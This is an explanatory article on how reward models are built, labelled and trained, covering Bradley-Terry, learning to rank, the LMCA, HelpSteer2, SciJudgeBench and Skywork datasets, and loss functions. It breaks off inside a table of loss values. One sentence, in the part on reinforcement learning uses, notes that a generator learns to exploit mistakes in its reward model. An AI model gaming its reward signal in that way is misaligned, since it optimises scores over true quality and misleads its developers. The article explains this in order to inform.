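# Learned reward models for ranking candidate outputs and scoring unseen items

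## What a reward model does and where the idea comes from

A reward model is a function that takes a piece of text, such as an answer or a summary, and returns a number meant to reflect its quality. Developers usually build one by further training a language model on texts that people have rated or compared. Its purpose is to quickly score texts that nobody has rated.

Suppose experts have rated a few hundred critiques of philosophical arguments from 0 to 1 for overall quality. A language model then writes fifty new critiques of another argument, and someone has to find the best one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of such ratings and includes a full example that shows how difficult this can be. The argument in the example is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry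 Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise only states what somebody believes. Another critique opens with almost the same words, but its objection is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise. The same experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1.

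Each critique is an *item*, the thing that receives a score, and the argument it responds to is the *prompt*. The language model that wrote the fifty new critiques is the *generator*. Its critiques are *candidates*, because they answer the same prompt and only one can be chosen. An expert's 0.95 is a *rating*, a number for a single item. If the expert had only said which of two critiques was better, the label would be a *comparison*. *True quality* is whatever the raters or users care about. Ratings and comparisons stand in for it, and a reward model's score approximates it.

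Asking the experts again to find the best of the fifty critiques is manageable for one argument, but not for a thousand arguments with fifty critiques each. Cooper and colleagues put the time per rating at 5 to 15 minutes for a short argument and critique, so one expert would need about 4 to 13 hours to rate fifty critiques.

A *prompted judge* is a cheaper option, a general language model that follows written instructions and has not been trained on the rated collection. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used such judges on the same critiques, giving them the argument, the critique and a condensed rubric, and asking for step-by-step reasoning followed by seven scores. Such judges can be badly wrong on single items. Claude Opus 4 (2025) gave the failed Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 for strength, while the experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.1.

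Another way to score new critiques is by their similarity to rated ones. An *embedding* represents an item as a list of numbers, with similar items close together. Given embeddings for all the critiques, a short program can find the rated critiques closest to each new one and average their ratings. The Aunt Dahlia pair suggests why this might work poorly, since two critiques can share a topic, a structure and most of an opening sentence even when one of them is worthless.

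The remaining option is to train a reward model on the few hundred ratings and use it to score the fifty. This is more similar to using embeddings than it looks. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) left a language model unchanged and took the embedding it produced for each prompt and response. It trained only a small final layer, which turns the embedding into a score by a weighted sum, and used that score to pick the best of eight responses. This is a reward model because its weights are learned from human judgments. Training can give weight to features of the embedding that correlate with quality and ignore those that correlate only with topic.

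### Ranking asks less of a score than rating does

Suppose a reward model gives three critiques of one argument the scores 12, 9 and 3. Subtracting 15 from each gives −3, −6 and −12, but the ranking stays the same, as it would under any monotonic transformation, meaning any change of scale that preserves order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states that learning the reward up to such a transformation is enough for choosing the best response. Judging whether the critique that scored 9 is any good also requires a scale with a meaningful zero point and unit, both of which must stay the same from one argument to the next.

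Many reward models have no such scale because of how developers train them. The standard method uses comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the training data doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) express this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y is the response and c is any function of the prompt alone. The scores r and r′ rank responses to the same prompt identically but can disagree about which of two responses to different prompts is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading the raw score of such a model as an absolute utility.

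In an experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the level of reward models' scores carried information about quality beyond the order of responses within each prompt. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, all with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 percent of responses that a reward model scored highest across the whole pool. With six reward models, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. The researchers then subtracted from each score the same model's average score for the other responses to that prompt, which doesn't change the order within any prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. This included the three models trained on comparisons, even though their training objective doesn't fix the level of the scores.

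A second experiment in the same paper shows that a reward model can be better at ranking responses but worse at filtering them. The researchers trained small reward models on ratings in two main versions, one of which also had to match the average rating of the responses to each prompt. The version without that requirement ordered responses to a single prompt slightly better, getting 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3 percent at the larger model size, but it picked a set of responses that people had rated 0.118 points lower than the other version's set. Both differences are small, but the gap in ratings between the chosen sets had the same sign in all five training runs.

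The lack of a zero point also causes trouble when every candidate is bad, because a model trained only on comparisons still ranks one of them first. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Presumably each extra candidate is another chance for a bad item to get a high score by mistake. Rho and Lee let annotators reject all the candidates and set the score of rejection at zero, so a positive score means that people would prefer the item to nothing. Combined with generating candidates in small batches and stopping once one scores above a threshold, this cut such failures by 70 percent in a test on film reviews.

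Finding the best of fifty critiques of one argument is a ranking problem. Ranking is not enough if the critiques are spread over ten arguments, or if the experts want to know whether the best one is worth anyone's time. Ratings on a fixed rubric help in those cases because they record how good each critique is, which comparisons do not.

### From paired comparisons to language models

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in a 1952 paper on the method of paired comparisons. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. The model assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the strengths of two items determine how often one beats the other. One can estimate these strengths from scattered results and use them to rank all the items, even if nobody compared every pair. The Elo ratings of chess players work in much the same way.

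The 1952 method is not enough for the task of the fifty critiques, though, because it gives a strength only to items that have already been compared with others. Scoring unseen items requires a function that computes an item's strength from its content.

Search engine researchers did this under the name *learning to rank*. Liu's *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (2009) describes the usual set-up. People judge how relevant documents are to a query. A program turns each pair of query and document into a list of features, such as how often the query's words occur in the document, and a learning algorithm finds the combination of features that best reproduces the judgments. That combination can then be used to sort documents for new queries. Ranking the fifty critiques is very nearly the same problem, with a prompt in place of the query and candidates in place of the documents.

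Liu sorts the methods by what counts as one training example:

- *Pointwise* methods take a single document and try to predict its relevance label.
- *Pairwise* methods take two documents and try to predict which is more relevant.
- *Listwise* methods take all the documents for a query at once.

Pointwise methods are the simplest, but they ignore which documents belong to the same query and therefore compete with each other. Pairwise methods learn order directly, but in search they treat a mistake at the top of the results page the same as one at the bottom, where hardly anyone looks. This is one reason to train on whole lists instead. *Learning to rank*, the paper that introduced the ListNet method in 2007, proposed this approach on the grounds that ranking is a prediction about a whole list. Liu wrote only that the benchmark results in the survey seemed to favour listwise methods.

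Reward models for language mostly descend from the pairwise branch. The clearest ancestor is RankNet, a neural network that scores each document separately but is trained on pairs, using a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) tested it at Microsoft on 17,004 search queries with up to 1,000 documents each. They wanted single scores because running the network on every pair would have been too slow. They also considered predicting exact relevance grades "an unnecessarily hard problem", since users only see an order. When one document in each pair is labelled as better, their training formula is the same, apart from notation, as the one most reward models use today.

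Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) took the step from ranking documents to training a system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more of it. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score. Instead, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. A neural network learned to predict the preferences, and its output served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot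 to do a backflip.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to text at scale. As they note, Böhm and colleagues had already learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. At the time, summaries were usually scored automatically with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. These scores tracked human judgment poorly. Stiennon's team at OpenAI instead collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher score, an approach they credit to learning to rank. They then trained another model to write summaries that would score highly. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43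 percent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model with a small scoring layer on top is still the most common design.

### What people use the scores for

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes three uses of reward models. One is best-of-n, in which the generator writes several answers to a user's prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within one prompt matters for this. Another is filtering data, where developers score a large collection of responses and train the next generator on the best of them. Since the collection usually covers many prompts, it also matters that scores are comparable across prompts.

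The third use is training the generator by reinforcement learning. In each round, the generator writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model supplies the reward that the rules would supply in a game, so the generator learns to exploit any mistakes in it. For this reason, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew as the generator drifted from its starting point, partly to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

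## Where the quality scores come from

Some of a reward model's mistakes start in its training labels. The labels can come from experts, paid annotators, other AI models, or things a community already does, such as citing papers. The effort per label ranges from almost none to 15 minutes or more of a specialist's time.

### Experts with a rubric

The ratings of the Aunt Dahlia critiques belong to LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset that Cooper and colleagues built. Each entry has a position, which can be a single claim or a whole essay, and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

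- *Centrality*: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true.
- *Clarity*: how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- *Dead weight*: how much of the text adds nothing to the argument.
- *Single issue*: whether the critique sticks to one objection.
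- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered.

The rubric defines strength multiplied by centrality as the extent to which a critique refutes the whole position, so 0.25 means that a reader who had found the position convincing should become a quarter less confident in it. Experts often agree on this product without agreeing on its two parts. One critique in the dataset argues that approval voting still forces people to vote strategically. One expert gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both experts chose 0.35 as the overall rating. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare raters.

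Rating a short text takes 5 to 15 minutes, but *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early release, mentions ratings that took more than 30. In September 2025 the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings from six people. Those ratings took at least 120 hours of expert work, or about 365 hours if each took 15 minutes. By September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and 2,140 ratings.

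When two experts gave very different ratings, they discussed the case, and an expert who had overlooked something could add a new rating with the reason for the change. The original rating stayed in the dataset. Emery Cooper gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the 2025 version, so a reward model trained on them would mostly learn one person's judgment, with the other five experts as a check.

Cooper and colleagues warn that quality in their dataset is correlated with source and style. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A reward model could therefore do well on the dataset by recognising the researchers' prose. That shortcut would help little in choosing among fifty critiques from the same generator. The raters did not see where a critique came from, but it was often obvious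 when a language model had written it.

The selection of model-written critiques adds another skew. The researchers generated many critiques, had their best prompted judges rate them all, and hand-picked some on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. Some weak critiques are therefore in the dataset because a judge overrated them. This makes LMCA a harder test, but prompted judges probably score worse on it than they would on a random batch of critiques.

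### Paid annotators who rate and compare

Specialists are scarce, so most datasets rely on larger numbers of people with less expertise. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected ratings of answers to everyday requests. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, scoring helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. Most of the prompts came from a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because the annotators could not judge them.

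At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three were more than 2 points apart on helpfulness. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, at 0.465, but rose to 0.706 after improvements to the process and to 0.791 in the final dataset.

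Some of this rise reflects better labelling. The researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to unclear instructions and other edge cases, and reviewers checked every annotation at least twice. But the researchers also kept only the three closest ratings of each response, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10 percent of the samples because the ratings were still too far apart. Throwing out ratings that disagree raises agreement even if the remaining ones are no more accurate. The final dataset excludes about half of all annotations. As a result, 0.791 probably overstates how much a new annotator would agree with the final labels, and the dataset has too few of the responses that people disagree about.

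Rating responses on several attributes lets researchers check for crude biases. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06, down from 0.26 in the dataset's predecessor, so annotators were not simply rewarding long answers. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94, so a separate correctness rating added little information for these responses.

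The same annotators also compared the two responses after rating them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) published these comparisons, so researchers can see what each kind of label captures. Annotators said which response was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in writing. They could reject both responses but could not call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

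The comparisons mostly followed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the gap in helpfulness. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. A five-step scale is too coarse to record such differences, whereas LMCA's scale can in principle record them, because an expert can give one critique 0.45 and another 0.43.

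In this case, people were hardly more consistent when comparing than when rating, although comparisons are often said to be easier. Agreement was 0.489 on the raw comparisons and 0.465 on the first helpfulness ratings, but the scales differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Agreement on the comparisons rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, dropped the 10 percent of pairs with the widest spread, and dropped another 22 percent in which the average preference rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

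Order may have influenced the annotators too. They preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of cases and the first in 36.5 percent. People may favour what they read last, or stronger models may happen to have written more of the second responses.

### Citations as labels

Scientists judge each other's work when they cite it, so citations can supply quality labels without raters. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to build SciJudgeBench, a dataset of 720,341 pairs of papers. Each pair contains the two papers' titles and abstracts, with a label for which paper has more citations. The data came from public records on 2.1 million papers that had appeared by the end of 2024.

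A raw citation count would be a poor rating because older papers have had more time to collect citations and some fields cite much more than others. The researchers therefore paired papers from the same narrow subject category that came out at around the same time. The more cited paper also had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 percent of its own count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations can form a pair, but papers with 100 and 75 cannot, because the lead is only 25 percent.

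After this matching, a reward model can no longer do well just by learning that older papers, or papers on machine learning, have more citations. It can still learn whatever else attracts citations within a specialty, which may include a fashionable topic, a famous laboratory or a method that is easy to reuse. People can also cite a paper to refute it. Tong and colleagues point out that some important papers get few citations at first, so their labels may be wrong.

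The researchers built two stricter test sets to see how much author and topic matter. The first has 541 pairs, and in each pair both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and appeared in the same quarter. The second has 245 pairs of papers with similar embeddings, and so presumably similar topics. Training on citations still improved the two models they tested by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs, so reputation and broad topic cannot explain everything the models learned. However, the training pairs were not controlled in this way and still contain both kinds of bias.

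The dataset is also skewed toward physics, which makes up 83 percent of the training pairs. Even a perfect citation predictor would measure how a community received a paper, not whether the paper is right. That difference matters more for finding the soundest of fifty philosophical critiques than for guessing which research idea will catch on.

### Labels written by AI

Language models can label almost any kind of text, at a scale people can't match. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. People did a small part of the checking, and language models did most of the rest.

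The first stage had eight rounds. People labelled a *gold* set of response pairs under strict rules, which required them to check factual claims with a search engine and to check code by having a language model run it. Language models labelled a larger *silver* set. For each new pair, they were given similar gold pairs with the human labels. Several models judged each pair repeatedly, with the two responses in random order, and the researchers combined the verdicts. They then trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. To target the model's weak spots, they collected up to eight similar pairs for each one it got wrong and used them in the next round of labelling. This stage produced about a million pairs.

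In the second stage, the researchers automatically checked the tens of millions of remaining pairs, which already had labels from their original sources. In one version, the best reward model from the first stage scored each pair. If the scores matched the existing label, the researchers left the pair unchanged. Otherwise, they used the language models to decide.

Human judgment made a large difference in a smaller experiment on the first round. Using language models alone to filter new pairs raised the resulting reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Using people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving them out.

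But people needed guidance and tools to label well. In another experiment, the score was 71.0 before any new labels. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. With AI-written notes on what to look for in each pair, the gain was 1.1 points, and with the full rules and tools it was 3.2. Each method used a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on these subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may only reflect differences between the subsets. Much of the human advantage probably came from looking things up and running code. The language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better without help.

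Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. But the model did improve when Liu and colleagues took pairs that had failed their checks, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added these pairs to the training data. Swapping random labels would not have helped, so many of the original labels must have been the wrong way round.

An AI judge can repeat the same mistake across thousands of labels. When several people rate an item, their individual errors partly cancel out, but asking the same model again doesn't correct its consistent errors. If Claude Opus 4 gave high ratings to other critiques like the failed Aunt Dahlia one, a reward model trained on its labels would learn to give high scores to plausible objections that miss the point. Combining several models, as Liu and colleagues did, helps only where the models make different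 mistakes.

Model outputs can also carry legal restrictions. Wang, Dong and colleagues note that several providers' terms forbid customers from using the outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason for paying people to label HelpSteer2.

### Turning ratings into pairs

Many reward models train on comparisons, which can be built from ratings. If a prompt has *k* rated items, matching each item with every other gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so four items give 6 pairs and fifty give 1,225.

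Because both items in a pair must share a prompt, the number of pairs depends on how the ratings are spread across prompts. A hundred ratings give 50 pairs with two items per prompt and 450 with ten. LMCA has many positions with only one critique, and Cooper and colleagues could use only 856 pairs from 255 positions in their ranking tests. If all 951 critiques had been about the same position, there would have been 451,725 pairs, but a reward model would have been trained on only one argument.

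A large number of pairs can also be misleading. Fifty items yield 1,225 pairs, but they rest on only fifty ratings, and one bad rating affects 49 pairs.

Pairs with small gaps are especially unreliable. Suppose each rating contains an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If one critique is truly better by 0.02, the ratings put the two in the right order only 56 percent of the time. This rises to 76 percent with a true gap of 0.1 and 98 percent with a gap of 0.3.

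A typical batch may contain many of these unreliable pairs. Suppose 45 of the 50 critiques are about equally bad and five are good. Then 990 of the 1,225 pairs compare one bad critique with another. Weighting all pairs equally would mostly train the reward model on distinctions that hardly matter and that the ratings barely support.

One remedy is to give each pair a weight that depends on the gap, as Cooper and colleagues do when they count a model's ranking errors. Another is to drop pairs below a minimum gap. Tong and colleagues did this for their training pairs and set a stricter minimum for their main test set, where the leading paper needed at least 32 more citations than the other and twice as many. They were stricter still for a test set based on peer review scores, keeping only the top and bottom 10 percent of each year's papers. The median gap in that set was 6.1 points on a scale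 from 1 to 10.

Pairs with a wide gap in quality have much more reliable labels, but they are also easy to rank. In best-of-n, the difficult choice is between the two or three best candidates, which may be close in quality. A reward model can do very well on wide-gap pairs and still be bad at that choice.

Converting ratings into preferences can also lose information that direct comparisons would have captured. In HelpSteer2, for example, it loses the preferences between responses with equal ratings. In early experiments, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got weaker results when they trained Bradley-Terry models on converted ratings than on direct comparisons.

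### How much experts disagree

Cooper and colleagues tested the reliability of their ratings on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated every critique and two others rated some, all without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed the results for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They were to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

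The researchers measured how far each expert's ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings, using a scale from 0 to 1 that combined the rubric's dimensions. The experts' average distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Cooper rechecked most of the ratings before the discussion, and the average distance for those ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper could consult the verdicts of prompted judges while rechecking, but they seemed to add little. Having the same person recheck their ratings may therefore improve a dataset with little extra work.

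Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a position or critique, or from different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion narrowed nearly all of these to within 0.3, but three remained large. One concerned the position that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 because they disagreed about how far the position already accounted for the objection. It is unclear what a reward model should learn from such a case.

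Disagreement of this kind limits how well any model can match the ratings, and this limit is called the *noise ceiling*. Even a model that scored every critique at its true quality would not agree perfectly with the experts, because their ratings contain errors that no model can predict. According to Epoch AI, LMCA's own estimate of the ceiling is a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' overall ratings, based on around 50 critiques that four to six people rated independently. A model with a correlation of 0.80 would therefore be close to the limit, although its score might look well short of perfect.

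A simple model shows where such a number comes from. Let each rating be the sum of true quality *q* and an independent random error *e*. The correlation between true quality and the ratings is then

√( Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*e*)) ),

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely values are spread. If this is 0.85, about 72 percent of the variance in the ratings comes from true quality and the other 28 percent from error. Averaging the ratings of several people shrinks the error. If 0.85 were the ceiling for single ratings, it would rise to about 0.92 with two raters per critique and 0.96 with four. A team with a fixed budget has to choose between this and rating more critiques once.

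The formula only captures errors that differ from one expert to the next. If all the experts make the same mistakes, they will agree with each other and the estimated ceiling will be high even though their ratings are wrong. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A model could also score above the estimated ceiling. One person gave most of the ratings, and a model that learned this person's tastes could agree with the ratings more closely than another expert would.

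The ceiling for a whole dataset is also too high for choosing between good candidates. A high correlation is easier to reach when the items range from worthless to excellent, and the best few of fifty critiques may differ much less. Cooper and colleagues found that the experts could usually explain a disagreement near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 against 0.1. For strength ratings between 0.2 and 0.8, the experts sometimes found no concrete reason for differences of up to 0.3. If one expert gives two critiques 0.6 and 0.7, another could easily rank them in the opposite order.

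## How a reward model is trained

A reward model turns text into a number, called a score. Developers train it on a set of ratings or comparisons. The *loss* is a formula that measures how badly the model's scores fit these labels. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss.

### From text to one number

Nobody can judge the Aunt Dahlia critique, which one expert rated 0.95, without the argument it attacks, so developers join the prompt and the critique into one text. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The language model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer, mixing in information from other tokens. A token's list after the last layer is its *final hidden state*. In most language models, a token's list can include information only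 from that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's final hidden state can reflect the whole text.

An ordinary language model would use that state to predict the next token. A reward model of the usual design, as Lambert describes it, passes the state to the added scoring layer instead. This is a linear layer, meaning that it computes a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

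Here *h* is the hidden state and *w* holds the new layer's weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the layer adds only 4,096 weights to the model's 8 billion. Developers usually train the rest of the model too, which lets the hidden state come to reflect quality.

A layer with several outputs can score several qualities at once. Wang and colleagues trained one version with five outputs, one for each attribute in HelpSteer2. For mathematics problems, some models give a score at every token that estimates whether the solution will reach the right answer. Others give a score at the end of every reasoning step.

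Wang and colleagues estimate that producing a score with this design takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a model that writes out a justification first can need to generate hundreds of tokens.

### Scoring the web with a frozen model

Developers can avoid most of the computation needed for training by leaving the language model unchanged, or *frozen*, and fitting only the small layer on top. They run each text through the model once, store its embedding and fit an ordinary regression from embeddings to ratings.

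The best-known example is the filter described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which picks out educational pages from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text for training language models. The researchers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, rate 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to add up points for separate criteria and to focus on what children learn at school, so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then fitted a linear regression to the embeddings of 410,000 of these pages to predict the ratings, and used the remaining 50,000 to check it. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. They kept the pages that scored at least 3 after rounding, about 9 percent of the text, and named the result FineWeb-Edu.

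The filter worked well for its purpose. The researchers trained one language model on FineWeb-Edu and another on unfiltered FineWeb, each with 1.7 billion weights and 350 billion tokens of text. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33 percent for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57 and 46 percent.

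The scores of individual pages were much less impressive. The documentation of Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* compares the classifier's scores with Llama's ratings on 46,867 pages outside the training set. The classifier kept only 62 percent of the pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher, and 76 percent of the pages it kept had such a rating. The published accuracy figure, an F1 score of 82 percent, is higher, apparently because it averages in the easier task of recognising pages to drop. The classifier almost never gave the top score. Of the 125 pages that Llama had rated 5, it gave one a 5, 21 a 4, 85 a 3 and 18 a 2.

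This is acceptable in a web filter, which only has to sort a huge collection roughly, but picking the best of fifty critiques requires telling the top ones apart, which the classifier mostly failed to do.

The classifier is also limited to 512 tokens, so *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026), which used it for comparison, split longer texts into chunks and averaged their scores. That may be fine for judging whether a page is educational, but the average cannot show that the end of an argument contradicts its beginning.

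Researchers still use this recipe. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applied it to German with 500,000 rated documents and separate scorers for coherence, information value and educational quality. The *FineWeb HQ Classifiers* replace the linear layer with a small neural network, and their developers kept the top 10 percent of documents. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared two classifiers on two embedding models and found that the choice made only a modest difference to the language models trained on the selected text.

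A frozen embedding limits what the scorer can learn. The difference between two items' scores is the weighted sum of the differences between their embeddings. If the embeddings of the two Aunt Dahlia critiques are nearly identical, only very large weights could separate their scores, and those weights would also magnify irrelevant differences between other critiques. Training the language model itself can move the two embeddings apart.

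LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a compromise between the two. It keeps the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each of many large weight matrices. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 160,000 trainable weights instead of 25 million. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used LoRA to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on about 340 of the expert-rated critiques in LMCA.

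### Squared error on ratings

With ratings, the simplest loss is the squared difference between the model's score *r* and the rating *y*:

loss = (*r* − *y*)²

If an expert rated a critique 0.95 and the model gives it 0.65, the loss is 0.09. If the model gives it 0.35, the error is twice as large and the loss is four times as large, at 0.36.

The formula follows from assuming that each rating equals the right score plus an error drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The probability of seeing the rating *y* is then proportional to e^(−(*y* − *r*)²/2*s*²). The best scores make the whole set of ratings as probable as possible, so they maximise the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The result is the sum of the squared errors, apart from constants that do not affect where the minimum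 is.

Squared error pulls scores towards averages. The four experts who disagreed about the critique of ethnic quotas in housing rated it 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Their mean, 0.42, is the single score with the lowest total loss. The same happens when a model cannot tell good items from mediocre ones, because giving each item the group's average score minimises the loss. This probably explains the missing top scores in FineWeb-Edu, because very few pages had a 5 and the classifier had trouble telling them from pages with a 3 or 4.

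In the worst case, the model gives every item nearly the same score. *Let's Reason Intensively*, a research blog post, reports that the scores from small language models fine-tuned to predict numbers collapsed to the mean and barely agreed with the correct order. Squared error can therefore fall without the model learning to rank.

### The Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons

A comparison provides no target number, so its loss has to use two scores at once. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength *p* and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 to *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂). Writing each strength as *p* = e^*r* allows the score *r* to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^*r*₁ then gives

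P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As with ratings, training looks for the scores that make the labels most probable. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

Suppose the model scores the preferred critique 2.2 and the rejected one 1.0. The margin is 1.2, so the model assigns a probability of 0.77 to the experts' choice, and the loss is −log 0.77 = 0.26. In another pair, it scores the preferred critique 0.4 and the rejected one 0.9. The margin is −0.5, the probability is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97.

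How far a pair moves the weights depends on the slope of the loss, which is 1 minus the probability. That is 0.23 for the pair the model got right and 0.62 for the one it got wrong, so the wrong pair pushes the scores apart about 2.7 times as hard. For the final layer, one training step changes the weights by

η × (1 − P) × (*h*(preferred) − *h*(rejected))

where η is a small number that sets the size of the steps. If the hidden states in both pairs differ equally, the wrong pair also moves these weights 2.7 times as far.

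Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the pair has almost no influence on training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of only 0.007 at a margin of 5, compared with 0.993 at a margin of −5. It can never exceed 1, which limits the damage a mislabelled pair can do in any one step. Squared error has no such limit, because its gradient grows with the size of the error.

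The loss also never reaches zero. Even if the model already ranks every training pair correctly, it can lower the loss further by widening all the margins, and it may do this by memorising details of the training texts. According to Lambert, developers therefore usually train on the comparisons only once. Wang and colleagues found that a second pass led to overfitting, where the model fit the training pairs better but did worse on other items. They did use two passes for their models trained on ratings.

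### Using the strength of a preference

The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label. HelpSteer2-Preference gives each preference a strength *m* of 1, 2 or 3, and Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using it. The *margin* loss, introduced by the Llama 2 team, subtracts *m* from the difference between the two responses' scores, so a strongly preferred response must outscore the other by more. Their own *scaled* loss multiplies the plain loss by *m*, which is like showing the model a preference of strength 3 three times. The table gives some of their examples.

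| Model's margin | Annotators' strength | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (much better) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 (much better) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 (slightly better) | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 (much better) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

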